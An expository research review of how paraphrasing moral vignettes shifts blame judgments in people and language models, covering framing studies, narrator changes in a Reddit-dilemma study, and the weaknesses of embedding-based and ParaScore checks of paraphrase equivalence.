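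Students who read the agentive version blamed Mrs Smith more, averaging 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 in the other group. They also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 compared with $689. The difference in blame was 0.53 standard deviations (*d* = 0.53), which psychologists regard as a medium-sized effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the agentive version would blame her more than a random reader of the other version about 65% of the time.

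The two reports are not strictly equivalent. If Mrs Smith toppled the candle, the candle toppled, but a candle can also topple because somebody else knocked the table. A student who blamed her less after the second report may have been responding sensibly to weaker evidence.

Another experiment partly answers this objection. Fausey and Boroditsky gave 589 people online an account of the 2004 Super Bowl show that ended with Janet Jackson's breast exposed on television. On average, people assigned Justin Timberlake 39% of the blame when they read that he "tore part of the bodice" and 30% when they read that "part of the bodice tore". The effect was about the same among those who also watched the video and could see what he did.

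The result about the fire has replicated well in English but less well in Croatian. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect*, repeated the experiment with a large American sample and got the same result. Croatian students who read the story in Croatian showed a smaller effect on blame and none on the fine. Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, then tested stories about several other accidents in Croatian and found the effect on blame for only some of them. A tester can't assume that a shift in agency matters equally in every story or language.

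Languages also differ in how they normally describe accidents, which is a risk for back-translation. Fausey and Boroditsky mention a California court case in which a Spanish-speaking defendant said "se me cayó", roughly "to me it happened that she fell". The court heard the English translation "I dropped her." Each is a natural way to describe an accident in its own language, but the English gives the defendant a much more active role.

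None of these experiments compares active sentences with passive ones, as Fausey and Boroditsky point out. Zhou, Smith and Lee studied passives in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, using the same kind of Reddit posts as Van Nuenen and Sachdeva. They analysed over 22,000 posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong. Posters whom readers blamed described themselves in the passive voice at a different rate from posters whom readers didn't blame. But people who behave badly may describe their behaviour differently, so the grammar may not have caused the verdicts.

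The same pattern appears in trials for killing at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, where 65% of cases whose records contain "killed" ended in a guilty verdict, compared with 56% of those with "died". Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge that witnesses and clerks may have chosen stronger verbs when the defendant was more clearly guilty.

### From taking to stealing

Some verbs describe both an act and a state of mind. A person can take something by mistake or with permission, but someone who steals knows the thing isn't theirs to take. The original vignette doesn't say whether staff may help themselves to a painkiller, so "stealing" answers a question Maya might reasonably want to ask. "Catches" has a similar effect, because it implies that the person is doing something they shouldn't.

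A paraphraser who treats "says", "claims" and "admits" as interchangeable can also change how guilty a person seems. "Tom says his back hurts" leaves open whether he is telling the truth. "Tom claims his back hurts" hints that he isn't, and "Tom admits his back hurts" suggests that the pain is real and that he had been hiding it.

The faulty rewrite leaves out the bad back. Models that shorten a text can easily lose a motive this way, although they don't seem to usually delete whole sentences. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had several models improve argumentative texts in English and German. The models shortened the longer texts by 5% to 37% on average, depending on the collection. In successive drafts of student essays, Llama 3.1 merged sentences five to eight times per text but deleted fewer than one sentence per text.

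Merging sentences is risky in a vignette because the writer has to decide how they are connected. If "Tom takes two tablets" and "Tom says his back hurts" become "Tom takes two tablets because his back hurts", his excuse becomes an established motive. Llama 3.1 also added many more appositions, phrases that attach a description to a noun. "Tom, a nurse with a bad back" presents the bad back as a fact, while the original only reports Tom's claim.

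In Huber and Niklaus's study, the shortest texts, which are closest in length to a vignette, got about 40% longer. They suspect that the models were adding detail to improve the texts. A model has less reason to elaborate when asked for a paraphrase than when asked for an improvement, but a tester should still check for additions as well as omissions. For example, a model could easily add that Tom "has struggled with back pain for months", which would make him more sympathetic.

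People also connect agentive verbs with intent. In an experiment in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched a person cause damage deliberately, cause it by accident, or merely stand by, and then described what had happened. Those who thought the damage was deliberate were more likely to use agentive verbs, and those who used agentive verbs tended to want the person to pay more. An agentive verb therefore gives readers some reason to suspect intent, which is the kind of leak that Sher and McKenzie describe.

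The evidence that perceived intent affects moral judgment applies only indirectly to paraphrasing. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* reports that people saw harmful actions as more intentional, and as more of a cause of the harm, than harmful failures to act (*d* between 0.21 and 0.58). The more intent and causation they saw, the more immoral they judged the behaviour. But acting and failing to act are different facts, so this shows what could happen if a paraphraser confused the two. It doesn't show what happens when a paraphraser changes "take" to "stealing".

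### Louder words and flatter opinions

Words with nearly the same meaning can express different attitudes. "Asks", "pleads" and "begs" all describe a request, but only the first is neutral. A language model chooses each word partly based on the words before it, so one loaded word early in a paraphrase makes others more likely and can change the tone of the whole text. For example, once Maya "catches" Tom, "stealing" becomes a more natural continuation than "taking", which in turn makes "begs" more likely.

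Research on tone in machine rewriting began with translation. In *How Translation Alters Sentiment*, Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko (2015) studied Arabic social media posts and their English translations to find out whether a program that labels English text as positive, negative or neutral could be used on posts in another language. Labelling the translations gave results competitive with labelling the Arabic directly, so much of the sentiment must survive translation. Some is lost, and the researchers also had people annotate posts by hand to find out why.

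A few translation errors don't matter much when estimating the general mood of thousands of posts, but a single error can spoil a back-translated vignette. Translation systems have improved a great deal since 2015, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is now.

Recent studies have found that language models change a text's tone, but not always in the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative language in the student essays. In Huber and Niklaus's study, English texts became more negative, while short German texts became much more positive. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) reports that many paraphrases of news texts scored high for similarity to the original even though their sentiment had shifted. A tester therefore can't correct for tone by assuming that models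 always make a text warmer or colder.

Rewriting can make opinions more neutral while making the language more emotional. In another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Heavy chatbot use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those without a strong opinion may have relied on it more.

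Models sometimes moralise too, though the evidence is anecdotal. One student concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars come to the fore, and GPT-5 mini, in its general revision, described their continued deployment as "the responsible course". This added a moral judgment to a claim about costs and benefits. An equivalent change to a vignette would be asking whether Maya should "do the responsible thing and report him".

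Abdulhai and colleagues also mapped the essays using embeddings and found that the models' revisions all moved in much the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. The students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. If the same happens with vignettes, a set of machine paraphrases could all drift in the same direction. The verdicts on them would then agree with one another but differ from the verdict on the original, and a tester who compared the paraphrases only with each other would miss the difference.

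### "Kill", "save" and "blameworthy"

Two sets of experiments on people seem to give conflicting results about how much wording matters. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half the participants read a version about killing and half read a version about saving. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced their answers. In the trolley problem, for example, people were more willing to pull the lever when the text described this as saving the five than when the text described it as killing the one.

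O'Hara and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked whether the behaviour in each of 15 vignettes was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", giving each participant the same word throughout. Ratings averaged 5.81 out of 9 for "wrong" and 5.45 for "blameworthy", with the other two in between. The choice of word explained about 2% of the variation in ratings (generalised eta-squared = 0.019), and adding "morally" before the word explained less than 1%.

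These results are compatible because the two studies changed different things. Petrinovich and O'Neill changed how the text described the options, while O'Hara and colleagues kept the stories the same and changed one word in the statement people rated. "Kill" and "save" differ in tone, but "kill" also makes the person at the lever the agent of a death, and "save" draws attention to a different part of the outcome, so switching between them introduces three kinds of drift at once.

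O'Hara and colleagues may also have underestimated the effect of their wording. *Wording effects in moral judgement* (2017) raises several objections to the study, the first being that every participant saw the blocks of vignettes in the same order. O'Hara and colleagues accept that this could have hidden some effects. They did find a larger effect for disgusting but harmless behaviour, which people rated 4.09 without "morally" and 3.37 with it. They found no effect of wording for lying or for the cases about luck.

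McDonald and colleagues provide the best overall estimate of the effect of switching between positive and negative descriptions, such as "lives saved" and "lives lost". They combined data from 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total. Among experiments that showed each version to a different group, the average effect was *d* = 0.50. But small studies with small effects were suspiciously rare, and many results were right at the threshold of statistical significance, which suggests that researchers or journals left weaker results unpublished. Correcting for the missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.22.

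The corrected figure is probably closer to the truth, though the correction involves guessing what 93 missing results would have been. Many of the experiments used Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem or a similar one, so doubts about whether its two versions are equivalent apply here too.

To see what such effects would do to verdicts, suppose that each person leans more or less towards "yes", that these leanings follow a bell curve, and that people answer "yes" when the leaning passes some point. A rewording that shifts everyone by *d* standard deviations then changes the share of "yes" answers from *p* to

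*p*′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *d*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The last column of this table shows the result for a dilemma that splits people evenly. The figures for O'Hara and colleagues are rough conversions from their published averages and standard deviations.

| Change | Study | *d* | "Yes" answers, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The candle toppled" becomes "she toppled the candle" | Fausey and Boroditsky | 0.53 | 70% |
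| Negative and positive descriptions of an outcome, as published | McDonald and colleagues | 0.50 | 69% |
| The same, corrected for missing studies | McDonald and colleagues | 0.22 | 59% |
| Order of three trolley problems | O'Hara and colleagues | about 0.45 | 67% |
| "Blameworthy" becomes "wrong" in the question | O'Hara and colleagues | about 0.16 | 56% |

Drift matters most when a dilemma is finely balanced. An effect of 0.22 toward "no" lowers the share of people answering "yes" from 95% to 92%, but from 50% to 41%. Researchers tend to choose balanced dilemmas for testing models, so their results are especially vulnerable to poor paraphrases.

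The effect on individual verdicts is harder to determine. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) examined 30 significant effects and calculated that, on average, about 20% of people would have given a different judgment under the other condition. This provides little evidence about ordinary paraphrases, because 26 of the effects came from changing the order of the cases and the other four from replacing a named character with "you".

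The calculation also subtracts one group's percentage from the other's, which gives only the minimum share of people who changed their verdict. If a rewording changes 15% of people from "yes" to "no" and another 10% from "no" to "yes", the two groups will differ by 5 percentage points, although 25% of people have changed their verdict. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue for this sort of reason that researchers need to test the same people on both versions. A model's flip rate counts changes in both directions, so comparing it with a difference between two groups of people makes the model look worse than it is.

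Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from these effects. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports that professional philosophers were as susceptible to framing and order as other academics. Making them wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects.

Changing the facts can have a much larger effect than changing the wording. In one of their experiments about the restaurant fire, Fausey and Boroditsky also told 179 students how much blame an independent panel had given Mrs Smith. When the panel's score rose from 1 to 7 on a scale from 0 to 8, the average payment rose from $426 to $974, whereas the agentive wording added $153. Someone checking paraphrases should therefore look first at quantities, probabilities and motives, then at the verbs that describe what people did, then at the general tone.

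That order comes from experiments on people and may not hold for models. Changing the moral word in the question barely affected people's answers in O'Hara and colleagues' study, but a similar change reversed most of GPT-4o-mini's answers to the footbridge problem in Himmelreich's study. The following signs are worth checking in any paraphrase, whichever model it is for.

| Kind of drift | Warning signs | Example |
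|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A number or hedge is missing; a broader word replaces a specific one; a harm becomes more or less severe | "will probably lose his job" → "could get into trouble" |
| Agency | The subject of a verb changes; a passive leaves out who acted; an event replaces an action | "Tom takes two tablets" → "two tablets go missing" |
| Implied intent | A verb implies knowledge or purpose; a motive appears or disappears; a person's claim becomes a fact | "Tom says his back hurts" → "Tom uses his back as an excuse" |
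| Emotional tone | A neutral word becomes loaded or a loaded one neutral; praise, blame or moral advice appears | "asks her not to tell anyone" → "pleads with her to protect him" |

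## Is it still the same dilemma when the narrator changes?

The narrator of Maya's vignette stands outside the story. Suppose Maya tells it herself:

> I'm a night nurse, and I see my colleague Tom take two painkiller tablets from the ward's stock. He says his back hurts and asks me not to tell anyone. If I report him, he will probably lose his job. Should I report him?

Little has changed except the pronouns, and all eight items on the feature sheet are still there, so this is a paraphrase by the feature standard, and a more careful one than most.

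A reader may still take the dilemma differently when Maya narrates it. Readers usually accept an outside narrator's account as fact because that narrator has no stake in the story, but Maya has one and might have left out something awkward, such as an old quarrel with Tom. Her question also shows that she is hesitating, which "Should Maya report him?" does not.

How researchers classify a change of narrator matters because such changes can dominate their results. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the narrator in Reddit dilemmas, verdicts flipped about three times as often as they did after small edits.

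### Retelling 2,939 Reddit posts

The dilemmas came from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected posts of at least 1,000 characters from the first three months of 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit each one in 11 ways. They class two of the edits as changes in point of view.

For the third-person version, they told Gemini to use "clear and neutral language", call the poster "the main person" and identify everyone else by role, such as "the coworker". For the first-person version, they told it to remove every trace of Reddit and end with a question such as "Am I at fault?" Both times, they told it not to change activities, settings or relationships.

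Four models then judged every version. They could blame the poster, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict over three runs of the original.

| Model | Flips after small edits | Flips after a change in point of view | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
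| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

The third-person versions flipped 27.3% of verdicts and the first-person versions 21.3%. Chance can't explain rates this high, since even DeepSeek V3, the noisiest model, flipped at about twice its noise floor.

Some of these flips were small, such as a move from blaming the poster alone to blaming everyone. But 55% of the flips reversed whether the poster was to blame at all, which is the question posters care about most. These reversals make up about 13% of all verdicts on the retold posts. About 60% of the reversals went against the poster.

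Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat narrative perspective as "morally diagnostic", meaning that they use it as evidence of who is at fault. This conclusion warrants caution, because adding real evidence about the poster changed fewer verdicts than a retelling that was supposed to add none. When Gemini added an admission such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", only 12.1% of verdicts flipped. Either the models' verdicts depend heavily on who is speaking, or the retellings changed something else as well.

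### What the two reviewers saw

The researchers' main evidence that the rewrites were sound is the audit in which two reviewers passed 94 of 100 edited posts and found the core conflict intact in all of them. But when asked separately whether the edits had made unintended changes, one reviewer said yes for 19 posts and the other for 8. A post could therefore pass even though a reviewer had found an unintended change in it.

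The reviewers also disagreed about which posts had changed. They gave the same answer for 75 posts and different answers for 25. Given their totals of 19 and 8, they can have marked only one post in common:

(19 − 1) + (8 − 1) = 25

If they had marked their posts at random, they would have overlapped on about 1.5 posts on average, so their agreement was no better than chance (Cohen's kappa was −0.04). Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all items pass, as Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out, but one shared post out of 26 is still poor agreement. Even if no unintended change escaped both reviewers, the true rate in this sample could be from 1% to 26%.

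The audit is even less informative about changes of narrator, because the paper gives no breakdown by type of edit. If the sample covered the 11 types evenly, only about 18 of the 100 posts had a new point of view. Most of the others differed from the original by a sentence or less, so the rewriting model had far fewer chances to alter a fact.

### The gaming chair

The paper's example of a third-person rewrite drifts from the meaning of the original post, on which at least three of the four models changed their verdict. The poster had dated someone for about seven months and received "his old gaming chair cuz I needed one", and "after we broke up he said keep the chair". In Gemini's version, "the partner told the main person to keep the chair". This version omits the break-up and the poster's need for a chair, and it changes "ex" to "partner".

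Suppose the two later argue over who owns the chair. A man who says "keep it" after a break-up knows that the relationship is over and gives up the chair anyway. If he says it while they are still together, he may expect to go on seeing both the poster and the chair. The poster has a stronger claim in the first case, so a model could reasonably side with the poster in that case and be less certain in the second.

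The post has almost no punctuation, so "after we broke up" could instead describe when the poster needed the chair. The gift would then be a parting kindness, which the rewrite also loses. The full rewrite may mention the break-up elsewhere, and we can't tell from one example how often such losses occur. Still, the rewrite turned an ex into a partner even though the prompt prohibited changes to relationships.

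### A first-person version of a first-person story

The other condition uses a first-person version, but people on the forum already write as "I", so the narrator doesn't change. In the published example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" ("AITA" is the forum's abbreviation for "Am I the asshole") becomes "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?"

Yet 21.3% of verdicts flipped in this condition. Most of the effect that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute to point of view therefore appeared without any change in point of view, and moving to the third person raised the flip rate by only 6 percentage points. That difference is a rough estimate, because verdicts may have flipped on different posts in the two conditions. Comparing the first-person and third-person versions directly would be better.

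The new question may explain some of the flips. Someone who corrects a mourner's grammar at a funeral is arguably an asshole, but it would be odd to call that person "at fault". The instructions to the judging models also changed along with the text, as the prompts in the paper's appendix show:

| | Original post | First-person version | Third-person version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tells the story | the poster | the poster | an outside narrator |
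| Do the instructions name the forum? | yes | no | no |
| Question in the instructions | Is the poster "the asshole"? | none beyond a request for a judgment | Is the main person "the asshole"? |
| Label for blaming only the poster | YTA ("You're the Asshole") | At_Fault | Main_At_Fault |
| Label for blaming only the other party | NTA ("Not the Asshole") | Not_At_Fault | Others_At_Fault |

(One passage in the paper says that the models received identical instructions in every condition. Another says that the researchers tailored the prompts to each format, which is what the appendix shows.)

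Each difference alone could change verdicts. A model trained on the forum's posts has probably learned that members usually find the poster not at fault. Removing the forum's name removes that cue, which could help explain why most of the reversals went against the poster.

The names of the labels could matter as well. "NTA" and "Others_At_Fault" are both defined to mean that the other party is to blame, but the name "NTA" only implies that the poster isn't at fault, while "Others_At_Fault" implies that someone else is. A model that would otherwise blame nobody might use "NTA" as close enough but reject "Others_At_Fault". Verdicts did shift between the two conditions, away from blaming one party and towards blaming everyone or no one. Oh and Demberg's relabelling experiments had already shown how much labels can matter.

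Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested how sensitive these four models are to instructions, using 100 unedited posts and changing only the procedure. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, flipped 22.5%. Both figures are close to the 24.3% for point of view.

They are not directly comparable, though. The researchers chose the 100 posts so that each kind of verdict was equally common, which gave extra weight to verdicts that flip easily. The models also differ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flipped on only 13% and 11% of posts in the two procedural tests, compared with 22.8% after a change in point of view, so the retellings probably affected Claude's verdicts in a way that a change of procedure alone would not. But neither procedural test changed the labels, so the labels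 could still be the cause.

A simple experiment could settle much of this. The researchers could have the models judge the original posts again with the forum's name removed and the "at fault" labels in place. Any flips beyond the noise floor would come from the instructions, because the text would be the same. Judging the first-person and third-person versions with the same labels would then isolate the effect of the rewriting.

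### "You" at the switch, or John

Psychologists call the tendency to judge one's own conduct differently from someone else's the *actor–observer bias*. In *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (2008), Nadelhoffer and Feltz looked for it in the trolley problem. Undergraduates read that either "you" or "John" was standing next to the switch, then said whether throwing it was morally permissible. Of the 43 students who read "you", 65% said it was, compared with 90% of the 42 who read "John" (group sizes from the Experimental Philosophy Blog, 2013).

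Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, asked whether professional philosophers would do better. They used Bernard Williams's case, in which a traveller finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the rest if the traveller personally kills one of them. Participants said whether the traveller, who was either "you" or "Jim", was morally obliged to shoot. The researchers also gave the trolley problem to 49 philosophers.

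| Case and question | Group | "You" | "Jim" or "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers: must the traveller shoot? | Undergraduates | 19% yes | 53% yes |
| Villagers: must the traveller shoot? | Philosophers | 36% yes | 9% yes |
| Trolley: is it permissible to throw the switch? | Undergraduates (Nadelhoffer and Feltz) | 65% yes | 90% yes |
| Trolley: is it permissible to throw the switch? | Philosophers | 89% yes | 64% yes |

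Students were more likely to say that killing was required or permitted when someone else had to do it, while philosophers were less likely to. The differences are large and statistically significant, but the groups were small. Only 40 students judged the case of the villagers, so 19% and 53% represent about four people in one group and ten in the other.

Larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) describes unpublished pilot studies with Fiery Cushman, including one about a hostage who can save herself and eight children by killing another hostage. Thousands of people without a graduate degree gave the killing an average rating of 4.3 on a seven-point scale, whether the hostage was "you" or "Nancy". Among philosophers and other academics, the differences between the two versions were small and not statistically significant. These studies used online volunteers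 and a rating scale instead of a yes-or-no question, and the hostage's own life was at stake, so they are not exact replications.

FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the experiment in Nadelhoffer and Feltz's *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, a 2018 study that failed to reproduce the result. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann then tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople in a large preregistered study, and concluded that the actor–observer effect is "probably a non-effect in both groups". The lack of a difference between "you" and the named person is informative because the study did detect other framing effects. Both groups reacted to a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, and laypeople also reacted to a switch between "saved" and "killed".

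People probably give much the same verdict with either pronoun, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a model when nothing else in the text changes.

However, the human experiments are only partly comparable to the Reddit study. In the human experiments, "you" makes the reader the person who acts, while a model reading a Reddit post is an observer in both versions, because "I" refers to the poster. Telling the model "you are a night nurse" would be a third kind of change, closer to asking what the model itself would do.

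Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results also suggest that it matters which character becomes "you". When they made the reader the victim instead of the killer, people without a graduate degree judged the killing less harshly (3.6 compared with 4.1, where higher is worse). Perhaps readers felt free to give up their own lives but not a stranger's. That would be a morally relevant difference, because consent matters in many moral theories. The researchers did not find the pattern in every scenario and considered it too fragile to publish.

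### Should a retelling count as a paraphrase?

Tobia and colleagues give the main argument that the dilemma stays the same. They argue that very few moral theories permit an act for you and forbid it for everyone else in the same position, and they see no non-arbitrary reason why a theory should. Their argument is about changing who acts, but it is stronger when only the narrator changes, because Maya is the one who must decide in both versions of her story. There is also a practical reason to treat the versions alike, since people ask chatbots both about their own problems and on behalf of friends, and it would be unfair if Maya got worse advice because she wrote "I".

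Tobia and colleagues also consider the good objection that the choice of pronoun, though irrelevant in itself, might go along with something relevant, such as the motives of the person who acts. They reply that anyone who believes this has to show both that readers make the connection and that it is accurate. That would be difficult for the trolley problem but much easier for a quarrel between two people, because readers know that people tend to tell such stories in their own favour. "He said keep the chair" is one side's claim when the poster writes it but a fact when an outside narrator does, so the two versions differ by the information standard.

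The Reddit results give this objection only partial support. Adding a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models slightly more likely to blame the poster alone, by 1.9 percentage points, which suggests that they don't simply take posters at their word. But if the models generally distrusted posters, an outside narrator should have made verdicts more favorable to posters, and most of the reversals went against them. This is weak evidence, since the count of reversals also includes the first-person versions, in which the poster is still speaking.

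Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a change in point of view can "subtly change implicated agency, intent salience, or social distance", and that these can be morally relevant. A poster who writes "I was trying to help" states an intention that an outside narrator might leave out. "The main person" and "their partner" also sound more distant than "me" and "my girlfriend". This caveat is in some tension with the researchers' decision to class these rewrites as preserving the dilemma.

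The objection justifies some change in a model's answer, but rarely a complete reversal. A careful adviser who hears only Maya's side might ask what Tom would say, or give the same advice with less confidence. But if the model tells Maya to report Tom and tells her friend that Maya shouldn't, Maya's possible bias hardly explains the difference, since the friend probably heard the story from Maya.

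Whichever side a researcher takes, the sensible policy is to report changes of narrator separately from other paraphrases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva do this, and their figures show why it matters. They tested three kinds of small edit and two kinds of point-of-view rewrite. Averaging all five as "paraphrases" would give a flip rate of

(3 × 7.5% + 2 × 24.3%) / 5 ≈ 14.2%

That is nearly twice the rate for small edits, and it would rise or fall with the number of retellings in the set, even if the models stayed the same.

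Treating narrator changes as a separate category also requires rewrites that change only the narrator. In a short vignette, a researcher can change the pronouns and verb endings by hand and leave every other word alone, including the names. Asking for "neutral language" at the same time changes the tone as well as the narrator. The answer options should be the same in every version. For example, "report Tom" and "don't report Tom" work whether Maya or someone else tells the story.

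## What can automatic checks of equivalence catch?

A researcher can compare a dozen rewrites with a feature sheet by hand, but usually needs a program for at least the first pass through 8,000. The program can score how similar two texts are, estimate whether each follows from the other, or prompt a language model to assess whether they mean the same thing.

Two more invented rewrites of the nurse vignette help show where these checks go wrong. The *reversed* rewrite copies the original and adds one word, so that Tom "will probably not lose his job". The *free* rewrite keeps all eight features on the sheet but changes most of the words:

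> During a night shift, a nurse called Maya notices a co-worker, Tom, taking two of the ward's painkiller pills. He says he has back pain and asks her not to tell anyone else. If Maya reports him, he will probably lose his job. Should she report him?

A good check should accept the free rewrite and the careful one ("Maya works nights as a nurse"). It should reject the reversed rewrite and the hurried one ("Maya catches Tom stealing drugs").

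### Embedding similarity

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers. The usual way to compare two lists, *u* and *v*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (√Σ *u*ᵢ² × √Σ *v*ᵢ²)

The program accepts a rewrite if the cosine reaches a threshold, often somewhere between 0.75 and 0.9. In practice a trained model produces the numbers, but the formula works with any list, and the simplest list is a count of each word in the text. For the original and the careful rewrite, the word counts give 48 / √(52 × 61) ≈ 0.85. These are the results for all four rewrites, calculated in the same way:

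| Rewrite | Same dilemma? | Word-count cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | no | 0.99 |
| Careful | yes | 0.85 |
| Hurried | no | 0.59 |
| Free | yes | 0.47 |

No threshold classifies all four rewrites correctly, because the reversed rewrite, which should be rejected, scores highest and the free rewrite, which should be accepted, scores lowest.

Trained embeddings place "co-worker" close to "colleague", so they would give the free rewrite a much higher score. But they have a milder form of the same weakness. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) inserts "not" after "may" in a long sentence about grants, which says that more funding "may be available". The cosine was still 0.98, higher than the 0.96 for a version that differed by two words and stayed affirmative. The longer the text, the less one word affects the score. Hedges cause similar problems, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*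 (2025) proposes extra training to make embeddings more sensitive to both negation and hedging. A vignette in which Tom "will lose his job" instead of "will probably lose his job" is therefore likely to pass.

In all 180 comparisons in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), embeddings placed a reversed statement closer to the original than they placed a faithful restatement. The paper offers a good explanation. People usually reverse a statement by adding or swapping a word, but restate it faithfully by replacing most of the words. The study measured overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Average overlap with the original was about 0.715 for reversals and 0.062 for faithful restatements.

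Embeddings do reflect meaning, though. When the study compared reversals and restatements with similar overlap, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. But a tester's rewrites don't come with matched overlap, and differences in wording usually move the embedding more than differences in meaning do.

Automatic checks can also miss swapped roles. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a collection of 108,463 sentence pairs with very similar wording. One pair contrasts flights from New York to Florida with flights from Florida to New York. The best paraphrase classifiers of the time classified fewer than 40% of the pairs correctly, which is worse than chance, but reached 85% after training on PAWS examples. In the nurse vignette, the equivalent error would be changing "if Maya reports Tom" to "if Tom reports Maya", which leaves the count of each word unchanged.

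Current models are better than those of 2019, but special training can have drawbacks. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) considers edits that change who does what to whom, which noun an adjective describes, or what a negation applies to. As the title says, training embedding models to detect these edits makes the models worse at searching unfamiliar material, though a researcher who only wants to check paraphrases might accept that.

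### Why random pairs are too easy a comparison

A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reports an average similarity of 0.90 between the neutral rewrites and their originals, compared with 0.27 for 10,000 random pairings, and concludes that the rewriting preserved the meaning of the dilemmas.

The comparison can't support that conclusion. A random pair might match a hostage rescue with a broken promise, and almost any rewrite of the hostage story is closer to the original than the broken-promise story is.

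The same study allows a harder comparison, because the researchers deliberately changed one morally relevant feature at a time to find out how context affects verdicts. In one dilemma, the only way to save "a group of hostages" is to kill a gang leader, and in the altered version the gang has kidnapped "your family". The word counts of the two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.94. Yet most of the average shifts from changes like this were increases of 5 to 15 percentage points in how likely models were to choose the rule-breaking action.

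If the neutral rewrites had scored clearly higher than these altered versions, that would have been evidence that the score separates paraphrases from changed cases. Any study can run this test by writing a few versions that each change one feature that a paraphrase should preserve, and scoring them along with the real paraphrases.

### BERTScore and ParaScore

Instead of comparing whole texts, *BERTScore* compares them word by word. It gives every word an embedding that depends on its context, matches each word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the results. If the original has *m* words *x*ᵢ and the rewrite has *n* words *y*ⱼ, then

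*R* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

*P* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

BERTScore = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*R* falls when the rewrite leaves something out, and *P* falls when it adds something. In principle this is useful, but the averaging hides small losses. Suppose a rewrite drops only "probably" from the 42-word nurse vignette, every other word matches perfectly, and the best match for "probably" scores 0.5. *R* is then 41.5 / 42 ≈ 0.988, *P* is 1, and the BERTScore is 0.994. (The 0.5 is illustrative.)

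BERTScore also gives an exact copy full marks, although a copy is useless as a paraphrase. *ParaScore*, the measure that SaGE used to filter its moral questions, tries to correct this. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, define the version that needs only the original and the rewrite as

ParaScore = similarity + *ω* × difference bonus

Similarity is the BERTScore, and *ω* is a weight that the researcher chooses. The bonus depends on *d*, the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

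- if *d* is 0.35 or less, the bonus is *d* × (1.35 / 0.35) − 1
- if *d* is more than 0.35, the bonus is 0.35

An exact copy therefore gets a bonus of −1. The bonus rises with the amount of rewording until *d* reaches 0.35 and then stays flat, because Shen and colleagues found that human raters did not reward further rewording.

The next table shows how this might work for the nurse vignette. The similarities and distances are illustrative, and *ω* is 0.1.

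| Text | Similarity | *d* | Bonus | ParaScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.90 |
| Reversed | 0.99 | 0.02 | −0.92 | 0.90 |
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Hurried | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.92 |

With these figures, all four texts pass the 0.8 threshold that SaGE used. The formula penalises the reversed rewrite for being too similar, not for changing the stakes. It gives the hurried rewrite the maximum bonus, partly because "stealing drugs" is worded so differently from "take two painkiller tablets". The bonus measures only how much the words changed, so a rewrite that drifts from the original meaning can get it as easily as a good paraphrase can.

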